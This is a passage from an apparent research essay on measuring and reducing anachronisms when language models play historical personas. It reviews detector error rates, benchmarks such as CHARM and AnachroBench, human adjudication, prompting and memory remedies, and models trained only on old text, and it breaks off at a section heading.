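A detector that caught 95.5 per cent of anachronisms but also flagged 37.6 per cent of sound replies would be almost useless. If 10 per cent of replies were anachronistic, it would flag 43 per cent of all replies, and nearly four in five of those flags would be wrong.

GPT-4.1 also rejected more possible groups when every group in the list was possible. It may tend to reject something in any list it checks. If so, testing the genuine letters as a separate batch would inflate the measured false-alarm rate, so it is better to mix them with the model's replies.

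Newer models that reason at length before answering should do better than GPT-4.1, which does not. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not give reasoning models this task, but they asked several models to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia from a list of 43. GPT-4.1 never selected exactly the right presidents in 100 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded twice without extended reasoning and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 succeeded every time.

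Presidents' dates are unusually well known, however. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested models on material from the Chinese imperial examinations. The best models scored higher than historians working without reference books, but models tended to confuse the institutions of different dynasties. A detector with that weakness would miss some institutional anachronisms and flag some correct references as anachronisms.

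In the newest test, *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) took 1,600 photographs from eight countries, dated between 1870 and 1929, and added a modern object, such as a drone or a golf cart, to a copy of each. They asked 18 models whether the object was in the picture and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with the stated country and period. The models often identified the object but still accepted the scene. On average, for example, they identified traffic cones 92.8 per cent of the time, but rejected only 20.1 per cent of the pictures in which they had identified one.

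The models might have rejected pictures because they noticed signs of editing. To check this, Park and colleagues made another 572 pictures by adding objects that did belong to the period. The table gives the results for four commercial models, counting only pictures in which the model had identified the added object. The last column applies the earlier arithmetic to a collection in which 10 per cent of pictures contain a modern object.

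| Model | Modern objects flagged | Period objects wrongly flagged | Flags that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% | 6.5% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 3.9% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 15.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 0.4% | 5% |

GPT-4o misses a quarter of the modern objects, but almost all of its flags are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro misses far fewer but raises more false alarms. All four models tested are now old, and a drone in a photograph is easier to spot than a misplaced word. Three human evaluators also made errors, rejecting only 88.9 per cent of the pictures in which they had noticed the modern object.

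Park and colleagues also asked six models to state their evidence on 84 difficult pictures. The models mentioned the added object in 165 of 175 correct responses but in only 28 of 329 wrong ones. This suggests that a detector should list everything in a reply that might have a date before checking each item. Giving the detector the dates, as Ahn and colleagues did for their judge, also helps.

Using several models may help too. In *Synthetic History*, three models voted on each suspected anachronism, and the majority vote agreed with people better than a single model did. If three detectors each had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and made independent mistakes, a majority would flag only 0.7 per cent of replies that contain no anachronism. But models trained on much the same text probably share many of their mistakes, so the real gain will be smaller.

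### Why history benchmarks disagree

It is hard to choose a detector by its score on a history benchmark, because different benchmarks give conflicting results. Hutchinson (2026) compared five of them in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* and found that performance fell sharply when the models could not have seen the questions in training, when the questions covered the whole world instead of mainly the West, and when the models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list.

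All of these differences matter for detecting anachronisms. A judge reading Darwin's reply has to notice that the date of *Nature* needs checking, without the hint a multiple-choice question would provide. A judge that knows Victorian England well may know much less about Song China. It may also have memorised well-known anachronisms, so a tester should write new ones.

HiST-LLM, a benchmark based on a database of about 600 past societies, comes close to testing institutional anachronism. Its 36,577 questions ask whether a society had a given characteristic during a stated period. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options. But the options separate "present" from "inferred present", and "absent" from "inferred absent", so some errors may concern the strength of the evidence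 rather than whether the society had the characteristic.

Hutchinson's conclusion in March 2026 that historical reasoning was beyond the leading models now looks too strong, because six months later GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum on *Chronologic*'s questions about knowledge and inference. The model scored much lower for writing passages, which still fits Hutchinson's observation that open-ended tasks are harder. A tester should therefore measure a detector on replies like the ones it will check, from the same place and period.

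### Settling disputed flags

People have to settle the doubtful cases. Expert readers of period prose often disagree, so the procedure should require them to give reasons that others can check. Two readers judge each reply separately, without knowing whether it came from a model or a real letter, or whether the detector flagged it. They mark the exact words they object to and choose one of three verdicts: anachronistic, sound or "cannot be decided".

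Each verdict on a disputed passage needs a dated source. A reader could cite Bateson's letter of 1905 to reject "genetics", or Whewell's use of "scientist" in 1834 to accept "scientist". If the readers disagree, they exchange sources and may change their verdicts, but the tester keeps their original verdicts to measure how often they agreed.

"Cannot be decided" is the right verdict when the evidence does not settle a question, such as whether Darwin had Hooker's opinion of his manuscript by 1 June 1858. Passages also go into this category if the readers still disagree about them after exchanging sources.

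Park and colleagues discarded every edited picture that either of their two annotators rejected, and kept 1,600 of 3,489. That is reasonable when building a test, but discarding disputed replies when measuring a model would leave out the subtlest cases, so it is better to report a range. If readers find 32 of 400 replies anachronistic and cannot decide on another 20, the rate in the sample is between 8 and 13 per cent.

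Checking only flagged replies would reveal false alarms but no misses. Finding misses by reading the unflagged replies is slow, because in the earlier example only 10 of 865 are anachronistic, so a reader who checked 100 would find about one. It is quicker to plant anachronisms by changing one detail in each of several sound replies, such as replacing the South Kensington Museum with the natural history museum in South Kensington. The tester also makes changes that fit the period in other replies, as in the control pictures for *AnachroBench*, then gives both kinds to the detector and the readers, mixed in with the unaltered replies.

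The tester should count the results separately for words, facts, institutions, attitudes and hindsight, since a detector might catch nearly every late word but hardly any hindsight. Planted mistakes are also likely to be more obvious than a model's own, which would make the measured detection rate too high and the corrected rate too low. If the detector caught only 60 per cent of the simulated Darwin's anachronisms instead of 90, the 54 flags in 400 replies would imply a true rate of about 15 per cent rather than 10.

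## Telling ignorance of the boundary from failure to keep it

If a tester finds that 10 per cent of a simulated Darwin's replies contain an anachronism, a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem. In one reply, Darwin is speaking on 1 June 1858 but describes how he felt when the Linnean Society heard his paper alongside Wallace's on 1 July. The model may have the wrong date for the meeting. It may have the right date but not work out that Darwin could not know about the meeting yet. It may be able to work that out but describe the meeting anyway. Or it may have treated "You are Charles Darwin" as a request to tell Darwin's whole life in the first person, with the date as background.

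### A follow-up question for each cause

A tester can separate these causes by putting further questions to the model, each in a new conversation.

| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the wrong date | Out of character: "When did the Linnean Society hear the papers by Darwin and Wallace?" | A date before June 1858 |
| It does not see that Darwin could not know | Out of character: "On 1 June 1858, could Darwin have known about that meeting?" | Yes |
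| It reads the prompt as permission | Show it the prompt and ask: "May Darwin mention events after 1 June 1858?" | Yes |
| It sees the limit and answers anyway | Ask Darwin the original question again, with a rule against later knowledge | He still describes the meeting, although the other three answers were right |

The order of the questions matters because a model that dates the meeting to 1857 will probably get the second question wrong too, and the tester should then record a dating error. Asking each question several times also helps, since answers can vary from run to run.

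If the leak disappears under the stricter rule in the last row, the model may have misread what the first prompt permitted, or it may have understood both prompts and obeyed the more forceful one. Asking the model directly what the prompt allows helps to tell these apart.

Ding and colleagues found that models used more later knowledge when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when explicitly told not to use it, and concluded that models have no stable notion of a cutoff. Misunderstanding the instruction could explain part of this result, because the first prompt doesn't forbid later facts and a model could reasonably treat it as scene-setting. This cannot explain their other result, that a rule worked better before the question than after it, because the rule was the same in both places.

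In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why cutoff prompts fail. Some of the training text is undated, so a model could be unsure when things happened. Developers may also have left such prompts out of instruction training, so a model could be unsure what it is supposed to do.

### CHARM

*Boundary awareness* means recognising, when asked, that the persona could not know something, and *boundary compliance* means leaving it out of the reply. Han, Park and colleagues built *CHARM*, published in September 2026, to measure the two separately.

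The study uses 40 characters, half real and half fictional, with eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The models play the 20 historical characters, such as Shakespeare and Confucius, and answer two kinds of question. Temporal questions concern 30 modern concepts, such as smartphones. Cross-universe questions concern the 20 contemporary characters, such as Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

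For each subject, an awareness question asks whether the character knows of it, and the right answer is always no. A compliance question then takes the subject for granted. For example, Shakespeare might be asked what he does when his smartphone battery dies, or who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. He has five options, and the right one is "I cannot answer that question". Two native reviewers from each region checked the 680 awareness questions and 1,332 compliance questions.

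Each pair of answers falls into one of four cells.

| | Shakespeare declines to say who taught Beth Harmon | Shakespeare names a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| **He says he does not know her** | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| **He says he knows her** | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

The next table gives the results as percentages. The last three columns show how often a model fell into the compliance gap.

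| Model | Awareness correct | Compliance correct | Gap, all | Gap, temporal | Gap, cross-universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 72.1 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 37.4 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 24.7 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

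GPT-5.5 answered 86.9 per cent of awareness items correctly but only 45.2 per cent of compliance items. When it failed to abstain on a compliance item, it had usually identified the limit correctly in the awareness test. Han and colleagues conclude that character hallucination is mainly a failure of compliance.

GPT-5.5's overall figure of 45.2 per cent greatly understates how well it handled temporal questions, such as those about smartphones in Shakespeare's life. The published counts imply that it abstained on at least 85 per cent of them. On the cross-universe questions, however, it recognised the limit in 643 of 732 cases but answered anyway in all 643.

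Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general concepts. Time itself probably doesn't explain the difference, because many cross-universe questions also involve an anachronism. Queen Victoria, for example, cannot know about Steve Jobs, who was born after she died.

The form of the questions may matter more. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" looks like a quiz question with one true answer, while a question about Shakespeare's phone battery has no true answer. The prompt also tells the model both to "select the correct answer" and to answer as the character would, without saying that the character's knowledge has a limit. Some of the compliance gap may therefore arise because the prompt seems to allow knowledge the character lacks. Running the same questions with an explicit rule against using such knowledge would show how much of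 the gap this explains.

### Checking that the model knew the answer

A model that fails to abstain may be guessing rather than leaking knowledge. To check for this, Han and colleagues had each model play the character the question was about. For example, the model played Beth Harmon and said who taught her chess, which was the orphanage's custodian. GPT-5.5 had chosen the true answer in 519 of its 643 cross-universe gap cases, and it gave the true answer again as the other character in 510 of those 519. In nearly all of these cases, then, it had the knowledge and failed to hold it back.

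GPT-4o, by contrast, chose the true answer in only 60 of about 571 gap cases, while random choice among the four options other than abstention would have produced about 143. Most of its cross-universe failures were therefore not leakage. It may have been choosing what an ignorant Shakespeare would guess, which is a reasonable way to play him even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

Han and colleagues verified stored knowledge only for the cross-universe questions. Skipping this check hardly matters for smartphones, which every model has learned about, but it would matter in a test of Darwin's obscure acquaintances, where the model might name the wrong person because it had never learned the right one.

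### What separate runs can establish

The models answered the awareness and compliance questions in separate runs, so a compliance gap doesn't mean that a model denied knowing Beth Harmon and then named her teacher in the same conversation. The model may have named the teacher without considering what Shakespeare could know. "Sees the limit and answers anyway" therefore covers both a model that overrides the limit and one that would recognise it only if asked.

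Han and colleagues also put the two questions to GPT-4o in one conversation, with the awareness question first. The model then abstained on 80.6 per cent of the cross-universe questions, up from 10.4 per cent. The first question may have reminded the model of the limit, or the model may have stayed consistent with its earlier "no". A tester could separate these explanations by asking a model playing Shakespeare about Emma Watson first and Beth Harmon second. A reminder should still help with the question about Harmon, but staying consistent with an answer about Watson would not require Shakespeare to be ignorant of Harmon.

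For the same reason, a tester who asks Darwin whether he has heard of the Linnean Society meeting, and then asks how he felt about it, will probably overestimate how well the model stays in persona. The main test should use only the second question.

Chance also affects the four cells. The cross-universe part has only 80 awareness questions for 732 compliance questions, so a single wrong "yes" can move about nine pairs to another cell. GPT-5.5's answers also had some randomness that its settings could not remove. Asking each awareness question repeatedly would show how often its answer changes.

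### Knowing what a character can hear

Zhang's twin scenes differ only in one hidden fact and allow a similar diagnosis. The 11 open-weight models leaked by about 70 points on average, while five of the six commercial models leaked little. Zhang also gave every model the same scene out of character and asked whether the character could hear and understand the speech.

When asked whether the character understood foreign speech, ten of the 11 open-weight models answered correctly in at least 87 per cent of scenes. In the scenes where they answered correctly, the leak was still 68 points. The eleventh, GLM-4.7-Flash, answered in all 288 scenes that the character understood. Its leak of 50 points was below average but had a different cause. A developer would have to teach GLM-4.7-Flash to identify when the character does not understand, and teach the other models to apply what they already identify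 correctly when they play the character.

The contradiction sometimes appears within a single reply. One character complains about two speakers, "I can't understand a word they're saying", then mentions the parking lot they were discussing.

Some of the leakage may occur because models misread what the prompt permits. The basic prompt listed only the languages the character spoke. Adding a sentence saying that the character did not speak the language in question lowered the leak by 33 points on average. But six models still showed leaks of 39 to 69 points with that sentence, so unclear instructions explain only part of the problem.

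Zhang proposes that models have learned from fiction, where the narrator often tells the reader what a character failed to hear. Consistent with this, the leaks were 82 and 87 points when models played the character, and almost as large, 76 and 81 points, when they wrote the character's line as the author of the scene.

Prompt layout could decide the result. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech when Zhang changed only the arrangement of the scene data. Qwen3.8 27B went from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. Neither change affected what the character could hear, so a correct answer to an awareness question under one layout is weak evidence that the model will respect the limit under another.

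### A twin test for time

Zhang's scenes test what a character can perceive, not whether a model keeps to a date. To adapt them, a tester can give the model a file of Darwin's letters, each marked with the day it reached him, and add an invented letter from Hooker that arrives on 12 July 1858. In version A, the letter says Hooker has left Darwin a box of seeds at Kew, and in version B, a jar of barnacles at Plymouth. The visitor asks Darwin whether Dr Hooker has put anything aside for him.

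| Version | Darwin speaks on | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 June 1858 | Nothing about seeds at Kew |
| B | 1 June 1858 | Nothing about barnacles at Plymouth |
| A, control | 20 July 1858 | Seeds at Kew |
| B, control | 20 July 1858 | Barnacles at Plymouth |

As in Zhang's scenes, the leak score is the percentage of replies dated 1 June that mention their own version's fact, minus the percentage that mention the twin's. Guesses of Kew based on Hooker having worked there therefore cancel out. If 23 per cent of replies mention their own version's fact and 3 per cent mention the twin's, the leak score is 20 points.

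The controls show whether Darwin uses the letter once he has received it. If he mentions it in only half the replies on 20 July, a low leak score on 1 June may just mean that he seldom mentions his letters. The tester should also ask, in a separate conversation, whether Darwin could have read the letter by 1 June, and repeat the test with the letters in a different layout.

Because the letter is invented, this test measures how a model handles dated information in its prompt, not what it remembers from training. Researchers cannot test that memory in the same way, because they cannot change whether a real event, such as the Linnean Society meeting, took place.

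For recent dates, a second model can serve as the twin. Li and colleagues compared forecasting errors in models whose training data ended at different times. GPT-5.1's error rose sharply at September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's at January 2025, which is when each model's training data ended. If the questions had become harder, both models' errors should have risen at the same time. A tester could use the same comparison for a persona speaking in the autumn of 2024. It would work for a Darwin persona only if one of the models had been trained on nothing written after 1858.

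### Restating the date

Remedies can also test a diagnosis. If a change that addresses one cause removes the leaks, that cause was probably at work.

Asai, Lin and colleagues tested two short additions to a cutoff prompt in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (June 2026). In *self-recall*, the model writes one sentence stating its cutoff before it answers. In *question-recall*, it first writes one sentence of relevant facts with their years. They tested both on Llama 3.3 70B with their 900 historical events. Each event had ten cutoffs, from nine years before it to the year it happened. The model could date all the events, which largely rules out ignorance of the date as a cause.

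| Added to the cutoff prompt | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.720 |
| Question-recall | 0.782 |
| Self-recall | 0.816 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.822 |
| Question-recall, then self-recall | 0.831 |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 0.895 |

Self-recall adds no information because the cutoff is already in the prompt. The improvement therefore suggests that the model had the rule but often failed to apply it, which is the same failure as the compliance gap.

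However, the model had to say whether each event had ever occurred, and the right answer was no under every cutoff tested. A model that denied everything would have scored 1.0, so some of the improvement may come from a general tendency to say no. Including events from before the cutoff would show whether it does.

Asai and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about the effects of unmentioned later events, where denying all knowledge does not help. The best combination raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 66.4 per cent and Llama's from 39.0 to 58.6 per cent. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to be real. To check whether the date is responsible, a tester could have the model restate something irrelevant, such as the persona's address, and see whether it also leaks less.

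### Does reasoning help?

The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is conflicting. Asking Llama to think step by step raised its success rate on the 900 events but lowered it from 39.0 to 32.6 per cent on the questions about unmentioned events. GPT-4o's success rate on those questions fell by half. But on an earlier version of the same questions, models trained to reason did far better than ordinary ones.

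An older study, *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025), reached more pessimistic conclusions. It compared 24 models on six benchmarks and found that step-by-step prompting could make role-play worse. It also concluded that models trained for reasoning were unsuitable for the task. But it tested general role-playing ability, using models from early 2025 or before.

Zhang's newer results concern leakage directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak for foreign speech fell from 26 to 3 points when it reasoned at high rather than low effort. For unheard speech, reasoning lowered Qwen3.8 27B's leak from 73 to 18 points, and the model also more often reported what the character had heard. Most of the other open-weight models changed little, and GLM-4.7-Flash's leak for foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points. In one case, GLM-4.7-Flash noted in its reasoning that the character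 did not understand the language, then had him say where the wallet was.

A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model uses it to check what the character can know, and hurts when the model uses it to recall everything about the subject. Another of Zhang's experiments supports this. Models first listed what the character could perceive, then answered from the list. This cut leaks by about 65 per cent on average, but only worked when the list left out the secret. For foreign speech, GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91 per cent of its lists.

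A similar prompt for Darwin would have the model list the facts it intends to use, date each one, remove those later than 1 June 1858 and then reply. The tester should read the lists as well as the replies. If a late fact is listed with the wrong date, the cause is ignorance of the date. If it has the right date but stays in the list, the model has failed to compare the dates. If the model removes the fact but still mentions it as Darwin, it has failed to comply with the boundary.

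Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, directly on this kind of checking. They gave it answers paired with a stronger model's verdict on whether each answer broke the cutoff, and why. The small model learned to write such critiques, then answered questions without writing one. Its average leak rate on questions about single events after the cutoff fell from 76.8 to 0.8 per cent. Training it on correct answers alone only reduced the rate to 35.5 per cent.

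The effect was smaller in encyclopedia-style summaries, where facts from after the cutoff fell from 21.8 to 14.0 per cent of the model's claims. When the critiques checked general accuracy instead of dates, the share was 22.0 per cent. The model apparently needed practice in comparing facts with a cutoff, which critiques of general accuracy did not provide.

### Memory limited to what the character knew

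Another remedy is to keep forbidden information out of the prompt. ReverieMem, the memory system that Tang and colleagues built for characters in novels, retrieves only scenes the character took part in and facts labelled as knowable to the character by that point in the story. A character could know a fact by taking part in an event, watching it, or belonging to a group that knew about it, or because the fact is common knowledge.

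Tang and colleagues' system had a combined score for answering and declining of 73.3 per cent, against 38.7 for the best competing system. When they kept the stored facts but ignored the labels, the system declined 49.8 per cent of the questions it should have declined, down from 81.2, and correctly answered 55.0 per cent of the others, down from 68.1. With randomly assigned labels, it still declined 77.2 per cent of the questions it should have declined, but correctly answered only 30.5 per cent of the others. The improvement depends on accurate labels, since the stored facts were the same each time.

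For Darwin, the labels would be dates of receipt. His memory on 1 June 1858 would include his correspondence with Gray from 1857 and leave out Wallace's essay. It should also leave out Hooker's verdict on his manuscript, because nobody knows whether it had arrived by then.

Zhang's version of this remedy replaced each event the character could not perceive with whatever the character would have noticed, such as a man putting something away. The average leak across the 11 open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, with no loss of permitted information. This was possible because Zhang had invented the secrets, so the models had no source for them other than the prompt.

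### What a filter cannot remove

A filter changes only the prompt, so a model playing Darwin can still draw on everything it learned about him in training, including his later life. The prompt has to say who he is and what he is working on, and this may be enough to make the *Origin* a likely subject. Removing his name doesn't solve this, since a model can often recognise a famous person from details of their life.

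Tang and colleagues list the model's stored knowledge as one source of such errors. The novels they use include *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, and the underlying model's training data probably included the full texts or writing about them. Even with its labels, ReverieMem answered almost a fifth of the questions it should have declined. Some of those failures may come from the model's training and others from mistakes in the labels or from guessing.

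*TimeCapsule* takes the strictest view of this problem. Its model, trained on documents up to 1875, "does not suppress modern knowledge; it simply does not contain it", and the paper argues that neither prompting nor further training can reliably achieve this in a modern model. Ding and colleagues' successful training suggests that this view is too pessimistic about direct questions. The view is harder to dismiss for hindsight, because in Li and colleagues' tests, models' explanations mentioned nothing after the cutoff, yet their forecasts still benefited from knowing the outcomes.

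The invented letter from Hooker can help separate the two sources. The tester puts it in Darwin's file, turns on the filter and asks about the summer of 1858. If Darwin never mentions the seeds or the barnacles, the filter is working. If he still mentions the Linnean Society meeting, and neither the file nor the question referred to it, the knowledge must have come from the model's training.

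## Comparing with models trained only on old text

A modern model playing an English newspaper reader in the summer of 1913 might say that the greatest danger to peace is in the Balkans. This could be hindsight, since a shooting in Sarajevo set off the First World War a year later. But the Balkan states had just fought two wars, so a real reader might well have said the same. One way to find out is to ask a model trained only on text up to 1913.

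*On what data is it trained?*, an online comment that quotes the makers of one such model, reports that the model points to tension in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany. A model can therefore give this answer without knowing about Sarajevo, so the modern model's reply is not evidence of hindsight.

Counting replies makes the comparison more precise. If the modern model names the Balkans in 60 per cent of its replies and the period-only model in 55 per cent, hindsight probably explains little. If the figures are 60 and 10 per cent, hindsight may be the cause, but any other difference between the models could be too. Yakura and colleagues, who had people talk to either a period-only model or GPT-5.5, point out that no available pair of models differs only in its cutoff. Models may also differ in style, ability and how often they refuse to answer. Finding the same error in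 both models is therefore stronger evidence than finding it in only one.

The period-only model's cutoff also has to suit the persona. None of the models below can serve as a control for Darwin on 1 June 1858, because their training text runs well past the publication of the *Origin*.

### Talkie-1930 and its twin

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie-1930 as the period-only model in their experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training text stops at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

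Levine and colleagues also trained a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on modern web pages. The twin did better on standard benchmarks, though removing questions that were anachronistic for 1930 roughly halved the difference. Besides being older, the original model's training text was poorly transcribed and covered a different mix of subjects, and Levine and colleagues suspect that these two factors account for much of the remaining difference. They found that training on machine-read scans of old pages was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

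Even so, Talkie and its web twin are much better matched than Talkie and GPT-5.5. When Underwood and colleagues compared probabilities on *Chronologic*'s fill-in questions, Talkie ranked the genuine answer first on 39.5 per cent of them, and the web twin on only 18.2 per cent. Since the two models have the same design, the training text probably explains most of the gap, though some of it arises because the web twin assigns higher probabilities to modern prose.

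A control is useful even when an answer looks obviously modern, as a test of computer programming shows. Levine and colleagues showed period-only models examples of Python code and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. One prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The period-only models' correct solutions were all about this simple, and the web-trained models did far better. Still, if a simulated Roman wrote that line after seeing the same examples, it would not prove that the model had learned Python in training.

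### Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM

The model that named the Balkans belongs to the History LLMs project of Daniel Göttlich, Dominik Loibner and Hans-Joachim Voth, who argued in Broadstreet against relying on prompts. They named their models Ranke-4B after Leopold von Ranke, the historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. According to iamwil's summary in *History-LLMs Project*, each model has 4 billion parameters, and their cutoffs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

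Two models in this family may be better matched than Talkie and its twin, because the same team built both from the same collection of dated text. A tester could have the 1913 and 1946 versions play the same newspaper reader. If only the 1946 version dwelt on the Balkans, the most likely reason would be the text written between those years. Göttlich and colleagues say their models reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than modern models do, but their essay gives no figures.

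Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, published more detailed tests of a model called TypewriterLM. It has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. To check its cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, spanning 1700 to 2025, and measured how surprising the model found a short description of each:

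surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

P is the probability that the model assigns to the description, including its year. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. TypewriterLM's average was 1.24 for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the decades.

An average can hide a few events that a model knows well, so Luo and colleagues also asked models directly whether they knew of an event and when it took place. They used 1,744 events that a Gemini model could date, and the same Gemini model graded the answers. The strict grading rule required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the lenient rule required only the detail.

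| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, before tuning | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, after tuning | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

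TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it also recalled hardly any earlier ones, so its result is weak evidence about whether later text got into its training data. After instruction tuning, Talkie recalled three times as many later events under the lenient rule, but six times as many earlier ones. The tuning probably made it better at stating what it had already learned.

The wording of questions can also put a period-only model at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 questions from a common-sense test in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. A tester comparing two models should therefore ask each question in both old and modern English.

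### How later text gets in

A scan of a novel from 1890 may include an introduction from 1965, and a library catalogue may give a modern edition the date of the original. Levine and colleagues tried to remove such documents with a classifier that looked for short word sequences typical of later writing, but it missed some. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the released version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Talkie still scored zero for later events under Luo and colleagues' strict rule, so a score of zero does not show that a model has no later knowledge.

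The Ranke-4B team is more cautious about dates. In an online discussion in December 2025, Göttlich wrote that the team drops documents from sources with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible. During training, they also check that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their texts, then traced some of the remaining leaks to their probable sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue had dated that volume to 1882, when the series began, so it passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the journal of the House of Representatives was also dated by its first year, 1789.

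Software can add modern material too. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts, so they used older software even though it made more spelling mistakes. Luo and colleagues mention that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Instruction tuning is harder to keep free of modern influence, because no old book contains conversations with a chatbot. Levine and colleagues first trained Talkie on questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's replies during training, and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made Talkie's behaviour more modern. After this process, an earlier version answered in the style of list-based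 web articles.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Apart from common words such as "the" and "this", every word and number in a training answer had to come from a single passage written before 1913. Claude wrote questions to fit the first thousand answers. For a larger set of about 288,000, TypewriterLM was trained to write the questions, though another language model still filtered the pairs for quality.

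This method may have made the model less helpful. A modern judge preferred TypewriterLM's answers to those of GPT-1900, another period-only model, in 42 to 46.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the tuning set. GPT-1900 is less than half the size but learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. Checking words also cannot rule out modern attitudes expressed in old language, and Luo and colleagues say that later social values may have got in without their tests detecting them.

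Even when a model's training data contains no later text, the product built around it can introduce later information. Yakura and colleagues warn that prompts, search tools and safety filters can all do this, so a tester should check the whole system that people will use.

### A cutoff does not fix the year

A model trained on text up to 1930 does not necessarily answer as if it were 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked 100 instances of Talkie, one such model, what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When asked for the current president, Talkie might name Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, but it once said that the president was "Mr. Buchanan" and that Lincoln would probably succeed him.

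Talkie can therefore produce anachronisms without any knowledge of the modern world. If it speaks as someone in 1860 and mentions aeroplanes, the knowledge comes from text in its training data written after 1860. A tester who wants a control for a persona from 1925 has to give Talkie the same description and date as the modern model, and check that its answers fit both.

Breen suspects that the tuning material also affects Talkie's apparent period. The untuned model has information about the 1920s, but one of the etiquette manuals used to make it conversational dates from 1859, and the resulting character seems late Victorian. *Chronologic*, by contrast, found Talkie's prose about 13 years too modern on average. The two results are compatible because Breen asked Talkie to name the year without guidance, while *Chronologic* specified a date and measured the style.

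Training on shorter periods should help. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) split a collection of texts into five periods, with 10 million words for each. Models trained from scratch on a single period kept to their periods better than versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on the same texts. But TypewriterLM's training text is thousands of times larger than any of these sets, and a model trained on so little text would probably converse poorly.

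### Whose past the models represent

Even a model with a consistent date might not represent the people of that time. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau argues that these models represent the surviving archive, not past minds or populations. That archive depends on who could write, which kinds of text they wrote and what libraries kept. Poibeau separates claims about texts, claims about discourse (the ways people wrote and argued about a subject) and claims about populations, because each needs different evidence.

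For a simulated nurse, a claim about texts might be that nursing manuals often recommended a certain dressing, and a claim about discourse might be that medical writers discussed infection as a matter of discipline and cleanliness. The claim that most nurses agreed is about a population, and a model trained on the manuals cannot establish it. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, where working nurses' views are probably underrepresented. When Breen asked 70 instances of Talkie about themselves, the personas they described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and had occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman.

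This also limits the use of such a model as a control. If a modern model playing the nurse uses ward slang that few books recorded, a period-only model may never use it. The slang would then look like an anachronism even though it is authentic.

### Ignorance or informed imitation

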